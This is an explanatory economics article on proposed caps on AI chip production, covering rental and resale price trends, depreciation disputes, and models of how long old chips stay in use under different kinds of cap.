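# Would a cap on AI chip production make producers compete with their own old chips?

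## What is an AI chip cap, and why do old chips matter to it?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 or Google's TPUs. AI chips differ from phone and laptop chips mainly in having much more fast memory and many more circuits for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. A production cap would be a binding legal limit on how many new AI chips producers may make in a given period. People who worry about the pace of AI have proposed such limits because powerful models need enormous numbers of chips, and chips are easier to track than ideas.

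A cap could also make producers compete more with their own old chips. AI chips keep working for years after they are sold, so every chip a producer has sold could compete with its next one. This competition is weak now because each generation is so much better than the last.

### Who makes the chips and who uses them

AI chip production would be easier to cap than most industries of its size because a few companies dominate it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced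 AI a threat to human survival. Two or three companies dominate the memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and there is no alternative at comparable scale. China has a smaller, separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories a regulator would have to watch at fewer than twenty.

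The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the heaviest users but do not own the chips they run on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, which keep the same chips in its service for several years. A chip's rental price is what a user pays per hour to use it.

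An owner can also resell a chip, and proposed regulations provide for this. The MIRI draft would track every sale or transfer of AI chips, with a presumption of approval between member countries. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends a different scheme, Plan A, under which a buyer would need government permission to resell. A cloud company can also keep an old chip in the same rack and rent it out for less, so the chip competes with new ones without being sold. Because ownership is so concentrated, most old chips probably reach the market this way.

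Producers have quite different stakes in what happens to old chips. Google is a special case because it designs TPUs, owns them and rents them out, so it still collects rent if an old TPU takes business from a new one. Nvidia collects nothing when someone rents an H100 that it sold three years ago.

The installed base is all the chips already sold and still usable. It passed 15 million H100-equivalents in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100-equivalent is a unit of performance, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. In the same data, the newer B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below a tenth. Those shares cover only new sales, and H100s sold in earlier years remain part of the installed base as long as they are usable.

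### Three things a cap could count

Suppose producers made a million chips last year, and this year's model is twice as fast.

A unit cap limits the number of chips produced, regardless of their performance. If a new model is twice as powerful as the old one, a cap of one million chips a year lets producers switch from making a million old chips to making a million new ones, which doubles the computing power they add that year.

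A performance-weighted cap limits the total computing power of the chips produced, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. If the cap is set at last year's level, producers can make only 500,000 of the new model, adding the same amount of computing power as they did last year.

A stock cap limits all the chips in existence or in use, including old ones. If the law allows five million chips and the world already has five million, a new chip can enter service only when an old one leaves. If the law limits total computing power instead, a new chip twice as powerful as the old ones can enter only when two of them leave.

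A unit cap would encourage producers to make each chip as powerful as they can, perhaps by joining more silicon in one package and calling the result one chip, so old chips would keep falling behind. Under a performance-weighted cap, a more powerful chip would use up more of the allowance, though a better design could still save electricity or cost less to make. A stock cap would give owners a reason to replace old chips, since each one takes a place that a faster chip could fill. The worry that producers would compete with their own old chips applies to the two caps on production, and is probably strongest when the cap is performance-weighted.

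The choice of unit matters in practice because a cap on the number of chips would count a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip equally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a deliberately generous forecast in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even with that doubling, the computing power of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's total would fall from about 4 percent in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027.

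### What people have proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct proposal. Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, using measures such as memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. Chip-producing countries would then set quotas for their manufacturers under an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Manufacturers would need licences, would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and would face fines or lose key supplies if they cheated. As described, this is closest to a unit cap on chips above a performance threshold.

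The paper's two main models for a cap are OPEC, whose members coordinate how much oil they pump, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate need. These precedents have very different implications for producers' profits, because OPEC's members are sellers who restrict output partly for their own benefit, while the drug agency is a regulator with no financial stake in the price. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let governments adjust quotas in response to existing stockpiles of hardware, which is a small acknowledgement that old chips matter.

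Under Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement, factories that accept monitoring may keep making AI chips, and production stops wherever tracking is not feasible. Another paragraph lets the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit total annual output. The limit should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a complete ban on new AI chips only as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible, because a ban would also lose the benefits of permitted uses.

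That annual limit is circular because the number of replacement chips the world needs depends on how long owners keep their old ones, which depends partly on how many new ones they can get. The commentary describes the life of an AI chip as "typically only a few years", but that is its life in a market with no cap.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, in effect a production cap of zero. They rate verified factory closure as technically ready now, but say the inspections needed to hold a factory to a maximum number of chips require significant further work. A blog essay of April 2026, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, would also have governments buy back chips already sold, perhaps at a big mark-up. That would remove the old chips that compete with new ones,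 along with the new supply.

Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would not limit the number of chips. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would direct new chips to licensed customers and audited data centres while computing power kept growing. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests limiting the gigawatts of new data centres instead. Old chips would be less valuable under that rule than under a production cap if they do less computing per watt than new ones, as is usually the case.

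No production cap is in force anywhere as of December 2026. The limits governments have adopted or considered restrict who may buy chips. The US AI Diffusion Rule strictly capped the chips that a middle tier of countries could obtain, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. In March 2026, US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). This unit cap would apply to purchases, so Nvidia could still sell the remaining chips to other buyers.

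A cap on AI chip production doesn't look close. MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Nobody has seen a chip cap in operation, so any account of its effects has to rely on economic theory, today's chip prices and the history of other goods.

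### What an old chip is worth

A chip can lose value through physical wear or obsolescence. Wear makes parts fail, and a chip that no longer works earns nothing. Obsolescence is the loss of value that comes from better or cheaper chips appearing. A five-year-old chip in perfect order does as many calculations per second as it did when new, but customers will pay less for them once a newer chip offers the same calculations for less money.

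A chip's economic life is the time for which it earns more than it costs to run. Power, cooling and space cost roughly the same each year, but the rental price falls as the chip becomes obsolete. Once the rent no longer covers the running costs, the owner does better to switch the chip off, even if it still works. Wear limits how long a chip can last, but obsolescence often ends its use sooner.

The same reasoning fixes what a buyer will pay for the chip in the first place. A chip is worth the rental income its owner expects from it, minus running costs, with distant years counting for less because money today can earn a return in the meantime. In symbols,

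$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t - C_t}{(1+i)^t}$$

where P is the purchase price, R the rental income expected in year t, C the running costs in that year, i the yearly return the buyer could get elsewhere, and T the last year of the chip's useful life. If chips sold for less than this, investors would buy them to rent out and bid the price up. If they sold for more, investors would stay away. A company that uses its own chips faces the same sum, since its alternative is to rent. The formula covers a used chip as well, with fewer years left to add up.

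An example with invented numbers shows how much an old chip's value depends on obsolescence. A chip brings in $10,000 in its first year and costs $2,000 a year to run, and the buyer wants a 10 percent return. Alexander puts the fall in chip prices per unit of computing at 30 percent a year, and the example assumes that rental income falls at the same rate. The chip then covers its running costs for five years and is worth about $14,800 new and about $1,600 at three years old.

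If the rental income instead falls by only 10 percent a year, the chip could cover its costs for sixteen years, so it would probably wear out first. Assuming it fails after eight years, it is worth about $29,300 new and $15,500 at three years old. That is nearly double the earlier price for the new chip and more than nine times the earlier price for the used one. The example doesn't show whether a real cap would slow the decline this much, and it leaves out the higher rental prices that scarcity might bring from the start.

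Those prices depend on expected future rental prices, which depend partly on how many more chips the producer will sell. This is the basis of the Coase conjecture, the claim that a monopolist selling a durable good loses its pricing power if it cannot commit to not selling more later. A durable good remains useful for several periods, so past sales affect present demand.

If a cap leaves buyers wanting more chips than the law allows, the price of new ones goes up, and producers may collect more producer rent, meaning profit beyond what is needed to keep them producing. OPEC's quotas can work this way for oil. But oil and pills are used up when consumed, so last year's sales are mostly out of the market by the time this year's arrive, while last year's chips still work. When a cap makes computing power scarce, owners have a reason to keep old chips running, and customers who can't get new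 chips can rent old ones instead, which may limit the producers' gain.

The old chips would then hold down the price of new ones, even as the cap reduced competition from other new chips. But when chips stay useful for longer, a new chip is also worth more when it is sold, as in the example with invented numbers. Whether producers gain overall depends on which effect is larger and on how many chips already exist when the cap begins.

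## How fast do AI chips lose value today?

A three-year-old chip is still worth a good deal if its rental income falls by 10 percent a year, but little if it falls by 30 percent. People who follow the market disagree about which rate is closer to the truth. Some disagree about the facts, but many are measuring different things.

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its books, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. If the company assumes eight years instead, the yearly expense halves and reported profit rises, though the chip is unchanged.

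Managers choose the accounting life of a chip, while the market sets its rental and resale prices. The rental price matters most for a production cap because it determines whether an owner keeps an old chip running. The accounting life matters least, since a company can keep renting out a chip after its book value reaches zero.

### The argument over accounting lives

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused five companies of overestimating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On his figures, Oracle would overstate its 2028 earnings by 26.9 percent and Meta by 20.8 percent, according to *The Useful Life Question*. Burry thinks a chip's economic life is two or three years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

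The five companies assume much longer useful lives. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes the filings of four of them, and the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Oracle's. The figures cover servers and networking equipment as a whole, including AI chips.

| Company | Accounting life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | up from 4 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | up from 4, in 2023 |
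| Oracle | 6 years | up from 5, in fiscal 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | up from 5, in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | down from 6 to 5 for some equipment, in January 2025 |

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* cite the faster pace of technology as the reason. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reports that the change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion. Servers probably didn't start ageing faster at one company and slower at the other, so these depreciation schedules are poor evidence of how long chips last.

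Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, sides with Burry and puts the useful life at one to three years. He relies partly on an unnamed Google architect's estimate that chips under a normal AI workload survive one or two years, three at most, which is probably too low. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the estimate to a single post from 2024 and compares it with replacement records from Delta, a supercomputing cluster. Delta's operators replaced a total of six cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That is less than 1 percent a year for either model, though six replacements are not many to base a rate on. A higher figure of 9 percent a year also circulates, but it counts the times chip faults interrupted one of Meta's training runs, and most memory faults need only a restart.

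Kshirsagar's economic argument, that better chips soon make old ones obsolete, is stronger. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's hardware data, finds the same 30 percent yearly fall in chip prices per unit of computing that Alexander gives. The fall is 41 percent if buyers use the least precise arithmetic each chip supports, which is faster and good enough for many AI models. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar adds that a data centre short of power has another reason to replace old chips, because new ones earn several times as much from the same electricity.

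He wrote that second piece in December 2025, when an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. He thought those prices were barely above running costs, but Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for data-centre space. If that is right, an A100 rented for more than three times its running costs even near the bottom of the market.

Nvidia and the cloud companies reply that old chips are still heavily used. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Earlier, when the first contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rebooked them at 95 percent of the original price, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said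 that A100s sold six years ago are still fully utilised. Google Cloud rented out the P100 until September 2026, nine years after its launch, and Microsoft kept the V100 for eight years.

These companies have a financial interest in long chip lives, as Burry had in short ones when he bet against Nvidia's shares. The ages are also counted from each model's launch, so individual chips may be younger. For example, CoreWeave could have bought its A100s well after 2020. Owners can rent out almost any working chip if they charge little enough, so the A100 contract is better evidence of how long chips stay in use than of what they are worth.

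Brightman, writing for the investment firm Research Affiliates, applies a stricter test, counting a chip as obsolete once its income no longer covers depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital. A chip that fails this test can still be worth running, because switching it off doesn't recover the purchase price. The test is right for investors, but running costs matter more for competition between old and new chips, because a chip that was a poor investment can still compete with new ones.

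The industry as a whole may be close to Brightman's line. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026 against $21 billion of depreciation, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. His figures leave out financing costs, and the depreciation figure depends on the accounting lives that Burry disputes.

Both sides can be partly right because a chip earns most of its money early. Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earned about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If rents then stay at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $12,000 a year for three more years. Its income has more than halved by the third year, much as Burry's argument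 would suggest, but the owner has no reason to switch it off because it still earns more than it costs to run.

### Rental prices since 2023

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, when few were available. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked the price since then in two ways, both in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite averages prices across many kinds of seller. The one-year figures show the range of the middle half of contract prices in a monthly survey.

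| Period | H100 composite, per hour | H100 one-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 rental contracts fell from about $3.00 to $1.70 an hour in roughly two years, or about 24 percent a year. But by March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, almost 40 percent more than the previous October, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that almost nothing was left to rent. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before.

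The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon launched it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli calculates that its rent fell by 18 percent a year. The price of computing on new chips falls much faster, by 30 percent a year. *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Kress said in May that rents had risen since the start of the year, by 15 percent for the A100 and 20 percent for the H100.

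One index shows a further sharp rise in rents by autumn. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that on 7 September Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. But the H100 had ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 over those 30 days, so a single day's price doesn't mean much. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6 percent from a month earlier, and rents began to fall in November.

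Rental prices for old chips didn't keep pace with those for new ones during the shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post on their websites. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for chips launched between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. For still older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of this reflects changes in which companies listed which chips. The B200 and B300 joined the newest group during the period, and the oldest chips oddly cost more than the middle group at the start. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that older chips kept becoming obsolete during the shortage. The H100's rent rose in dollars, but by less than rents for newer chips.

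### Why the price indexes disagree

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose 38 percent while SemiAnalysis's own composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The index gives extra weight to the largest clouds and includes chips rented by the hour. Sellers of hourly rentals seldom change their posted prices, so when demand jumps, they sell out at the old price and the index stays flat.

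Prices also differ by type of seller. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that specialist clouds listed H100s at about $2 to $3.50 an hour in September 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon charged nearly $7. An index that gives the large clouds more weight will therefore be higher. Advertised prices are also often higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, while the index of completed rentals was $2.74. The two measures cover slightly different dates and sellers, so discounts don't explain the whole gap.

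Estimates of how fast the H100 loses value depend heavily on the index. From late 2023 to March 2026, its rental price fell by about a fifth on one-year contracts and by 58 percent on the composite index. Brightman reports even lower rents, below $1 an hour in early 2026. SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts that January started at $1.50, so his figure may reflect only the cheapest offers.

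One-year contract prices are probably the best guide, because contracts make up most of the rental business by value and customers negotiate these prices anew. SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges some rentals, but the price rise it reports for 2026 is in the same direction as Kress's figures and CoreWeave's renewals.

### What used chips sell for

Resale prices are much less reliable. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected prices from eBay listings for *DumpsterCluster*, a paper about building an AI cluster from second-hand parts. The paper gives $1,900 for a 40-gigabyte A100 in March 2026, down 84 percent from a launch price of $12,000, but elsewhere uses $5,800 for a used A100. IntuitionLabs found refurbished 40-gigabyte cards at about $7,800. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives A100 resale prices of $10,000 to $15,000, and *Selling AI GPUs*, by the reseller Big Data Supply,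 claims that A100s keep 60 to 80 percent of their purchase price.

Some of these cards are different products. An A100 can have 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and one version sells for less because it needs a special circuit board that few small buyers own. Price differences can be especially large for older chips. Cao and colleagues price a 16-gigabyte V100 at $60 in bulk, while sellers on Reddit were asking $750 or more for 32-gigabyte versions. Warranties and order size also affect the price.

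But most of the figures are asking prices, which are weak evidence even for identical cards. Sellers can ask any price, and an overpriced card may stay listed for months while a cheap one sells in a day, so a survey of listings will include too many overpriced cards. Philpot warns in *Used GPUs for AI* that private deals can close well below public listings, and IntuitionLabs could not get eBay's records of completed sales. Many of the published figures also come from companies that sell used chips or value them for lenders.

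Even the shape of the decline is uncertain. Cao and colleagues fit their prices to the curve

$$P(t) = P_0 \, e^{-(t/\tau)^{\beta}}$$

where P₀ is the launch price, t the chip's age, τ a measure of how long the chip holds its value, and β controls the shape. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage every year. If β is above 1, the loss speeds up with age. They get 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, so on their account chips hold their value at first and then drop quickly. Barkr, which values chips as security for loans, reports the reverse, a loss of 30 to 40 percent in the first year followed by a plateau of two to four years.

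Barkr is more believable on the early years, because Cao and colleagues have no prices for the first three or four years after launch. Their curve has the A100 keeping 92 percent of its launch price at three years old, which is hard to reconcile with anything else in this market. Their evidence is better on very old chips, because they bought some. They paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024 and could get one for $50 to $60 by March 2026, a drop of about three-quarters in under two years, partly during a shortage. Nvidia had also stopped supporting the V100's generation in new versions of CUDA, its programming software, in August 2025.

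Barkr's index of resale prices, which follows the same models over time, reached a record in March 2026, 18 percent above July 2024. Barkr contrasts this with a fall of 60 to 70 percent in H100 rents and concludes that the two markets no longer move together. The contrast is partly due to measuring the fall from the peak in rents, which came before the resale index begins. One-year H100 contracts cost about $2.30 in the third quarter of 2024 and $2.35 in March 2026, so by that measure rents barely changed while resale prices rose modestly.

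Resale prices are some evidence of what buyers expect. At $2.35 an hour and with Zeoli's other assumptions, an H100 earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used one at $18,500, which a buyer would recover in about a year and a half, or somewhat longer including a server and networking. If buyers had been confident of five more years at that rent, they would have bid much more. They probably expected rents to fall again, or had nowhere with enough power to install the chips.

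### What drove the rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis mainly points to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about three months later, and AI agents that do long tasks on their own were using far more computing power than chatbots had. AI companies had also raised large sums and spent some of the money on chips.

Supply problems made the shortage worse. By early 2026, some types of server memory cost four or five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. TSMC's most advanced production lines were also short of capacity. The large AI developers renewed their H100 contracts, so those chips didn't become available for others to rent.

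Data centres were another bottleneck. Barkr reports that about half of those planned for 2026 were late because of weak electricity grids or shortages of things other than chips. An old chip already has a powered, cooled place to run, while a new one may need a different building. This partly answers Kshirsagar's point about electricity, because a power shortage favours efficient chips only if the owner can get and install them.

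Credit probably played a smaller part, and the evidence for it is thin. Easy borrowing lets AI companies rent more chips, which raises rents, but it also lets cloud companies buy more, which lowers them. In August Nvidia and six financial firms announced a platform meant to bring more than $500 billion of outside money into AI computing, according to *'2~3년이면 끝'이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026). The announcement came months after rents jumped. Loans secured on chips typically run for only three to five years, so lenders don't seem to be counting on chips having very long lives.

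Better software made it easier to use old chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the company's CUDA software keeps improving the performance of chips already sold. Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on 128 old V100s by giving each chip a small slice of the model. The V100s used so much electricity, though, that this is economical only where power is cheap. Better software also helps new chips. SemiAnalysis says that on demanding work, the newest chips now produce 30 times as many words per second as H100-generation chips did a year earlier. Software helps explain why customers could fall back on old chips when new ones ran out, but it doesn't explain the shortage.

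So the rise came mostly from demand growing faster than the supply of new chips. A production cap could create a similar gap, and what happened in 2026 is the best available evidence that customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones.

The 2026 price rise is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Supply was still growing fast that year, when the four largest buyers planned to spend about three-quarters more than in 2025. A strict cap could cause a deeper shortage, unless the same agreement also reduced demand for chips by limiting what AI developers may do. Part of the 2026 rise also came from more expensive memory, which raised the cost of supplying new chips. A cap would raise prices without raising production costs in that way.

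According to SemiAnalysis, investors in early 2026 still expected an eventual glut. That gave buyers a reason not to pay too much for used chips. If people believed a cap would last, they would expect high rents for years, and resale prices could rise much more than they did in 2026.

The A100s and H100s that held their value well are few compared with the chips producers are making now, and a larger stock of old chips could lose value faster. Zeoli calculates that when the installed base grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of chips are two years old or younger. A cap imposed in such a market would start with a very large stock of nearly new chips, and nobody has yet seen how a stock that large affects rents as it ages.

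## Would a cap keep chips in use longer?

An owner does best to keep a chip running as long as it rents for more than it costs to run, whatever its purchase price. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief said that a typical five-year contract repays the loans that paid for the chips. When the contract ends, CoreWeave can rent the chips out again, and whatever they earn above their running costs is extra.

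Suppose a chip rents for $3.00 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run. If its rental price falls continuously at a steady rate g, the owner should retire it after

$$T = \frac{\ln(R_0 / C)}{g}$$

years, where R₀ is today's rental price and C the running cost. At 30 percent a year, that is about 6.7 years. At 10 percent it is about 20 years, much longer than any large group of AI chips has run, so the chip would probably break first. (Because the rate is continuous, 30 percent means a loss of about 26 percent over each full year.)

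A cap could lengthen a chip's life by raising its rental price or by slowing how fast that price falls, and the second has the larger effect. Doubling the starting price from $3.00 to $6.00 adds only 2.3 years if the price still falls by 30 percent a year. Slowing the fall to 10 percent a year adds more than 13 years, even at the $3.00 starting price.

Many old chips would stay in use for a long time even without a cap. An A100 rented for roughly $1.30 an hour in September 2026. If it costs $0.40 an hour to run and its rent falls 18 percent a year, as Zeoli estimates, it would cover its running costs for about six more years, by which time the oldest A100s would be twelve years old. A cap can't add much to that lifespan if the hardware fails first. But it could make the chips earn far more in the meantime, and it could stop owners from retiring them early to make room for new ones.

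### When a new chip takes an old one's place

Owners sometimes retire chips that still make money. A data centre with no spare power or floor space can add new chips only by removing old ones. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives the example of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Titan could have kept running when it closed in 2019, but newer hardware was a better use of the money and maintenance effort.

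The pressure to replace old chips depends on how much more work a new chip does with the same electricity, and estimates of that differ widely. Goedecke estimates that a B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, a gain of 2.5 times. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of how data centres should buy hardware, cites a doubling every three years for inference (running a finished AI model). That is nearly the same pace, since the two chips came out about four years apart. Kshirsagar's article for Princeton CITP cites an index on which Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B100) is about 25 times as efficient as older chips, but that figure probably comes from work that suits the new chips unusually well. He expected that where power is short, H100s would become uneconomical at any rental price, but their rents have risen since.

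Even Goedecke's lower ratio is enough to push out working chips. A slot in a data centre might have enough power for two old chips or one new one. Each old chip rents for $1.30 an hour and costs $0.40 to run, so the pair earns $1.80 an hour after running costs. The new chip does five times the work of one old chip, so it might rent for $6.50 an hour and earn $5.70 after running costs of $0.80. Swapping therefore raises the slot's earnings by $3.90 an hour. If that covers the price of the new chip, the owner will replace the old chips even though both were making money.

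Under a cap, someone with an empty slot could outbid this owner, because the new chip would add $5.70 an hour to an empty slot but only $3.90 to a full one. So as long as there are more powered slots than new chips, the new chips will tend to go to empty slots, and the old chips can stay where they are.

Data-centre builders would eventually respond to the cap by building less, and the empty slots might run out. Even then, building another slot would be worthwhile if it cost less than the $1.80 an hour that the old pair earns. Owners would throw out working chips mainly where no more grid power is available at a reasonable price.

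The 2026 shortage fits this account. CoreWeave said in August that it had largely sold out of earlier generations, and that chips already installed and powered are valuable when new capacity is hard to get. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February that the company had never retired an A100 server. Yet in March 2025, according to SpaceDaily, Jensen Huang said that nobody wanted Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, once Blackwell was out. Neither side is neutral, since Huang had Blackwell chips to sell and the cloud companies had old chips to rent. Still, the H100 didn't improve between those statements, while new chips became harder to get and customers found more uses for old ones.

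Advice to replace chips quickly usually assumes that new ones are available. *EcoServe* (2025), a design for AI systems with lower carbon emissions, recommends replacing AI chips sooner than the servers around them, because the chips' energy efficiency improves faster. Under a strict cap, many owners couldn't follow that advice, even if it would save them electricity.

### Which kind of cap slows obsolescence more

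An old chip's rental price roughly follows the price of a unit of computing, which normally falls as new chips improve. Under a binding cap, that price depends on whether the world's total computing power grows faster than demand. As a rough approximation,

$$g \approx \frac{k - d}{\varepsilon}$$

where g is the yearly fall in the price of computing, k the growth of total computing power and d the growth in how much computing customers would buy at an unchanged price. The last term, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If ε is 1, a price cut of 1 percent leads them to use about 1 percent more.

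Under a unit cap, k can stay high because new chips keep getting faster. Under a performance-weighted cap, k shrinks because the same yearly addition becomes a smaller percentage of a growing total.

Suppose the world starts with 10 units of computing power, either cap lets producers add 4 units in the first year, new chips get 35 percent faster every year, and nobody retires any chips.

| | Total under a unit cap | Growth that year | Total under a performance-weighted cap | Growth that year |
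|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 14 | 40% | 14 | 40% |
| Year 5 | 50 | 36% | 30 | 15% |
| Year 10 | 228 | 35% | 50 | 9% |

If demand grows by 10 percent a year and ε is 1, the price of computing falls by about 25 percent during year 10 under the unit cap. At that rate the $3.00 chip lasts about eight years, not much longer than the 6.7 years it would last if the price fell by 30 percent a year. Under the performance-weighted cap, the price has stopped falling by year 10 and may be rising slightly, so the chip's owner has no economic reason to retire it before it breaks.

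These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on demand. If demand grows by 50 percent a year, old chips' rents rise under either cap. A unit cap also has a larger effect than the example suggests if producers would otherwise make more chips every year, because it stops that growth. But for any given demand, old chips should lose value more slowly under the performance-weighted cap.

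Electricity adds to the difference, because the bigger chips that a unit cap encourages would also draw more power. A million chips need one gigawatt at one kilowatt each, or two gigawatts at two kilowatts each. The bigger chips would fill the spare slots sooner and then start pushing out old chips. Under a performance-weighted cap, the total work each year's new chips could do would stay the same, so if efficiency kept improving, they would use less electricity each year and leave more room for old chips.

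Even under a performance-weighted cap, new chips would make old ones somewhat obsolete. If the cap counts only calculations per second, producers can still add memory, speed up the connections between chips and reduce electricity use. An old chip with little memory is poorly suited to running a large model, even if its calculations are cheap. This could be one reason rents for old chips lagged behind those for new ones outside China in 2026. A regulator could count memory too, but producers would then probably look for another uncounted feature to improve.

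A stock cap has the opposite effect. It limits the total stock in use, so once the cap is reached, running a new chip requires retiring old ones. If the law counts chips, a new chip that earns $5.70 an hour needs to replace only one old chip that earns $0.90. Owners would then retire old chips faster than they would with no cap, unless new chips cost too much to be worth the swap.

### How long the hardware lasts

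If chips become obsolete more slowly, physical failure matters much more. The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from the Titan supercomputer. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied 19,319 of Titan's GPUs, all installed before 2016. By the time Titan closed, 4,220 of them (22 percent) had failed, or roughly 4 percent a year over about six years.

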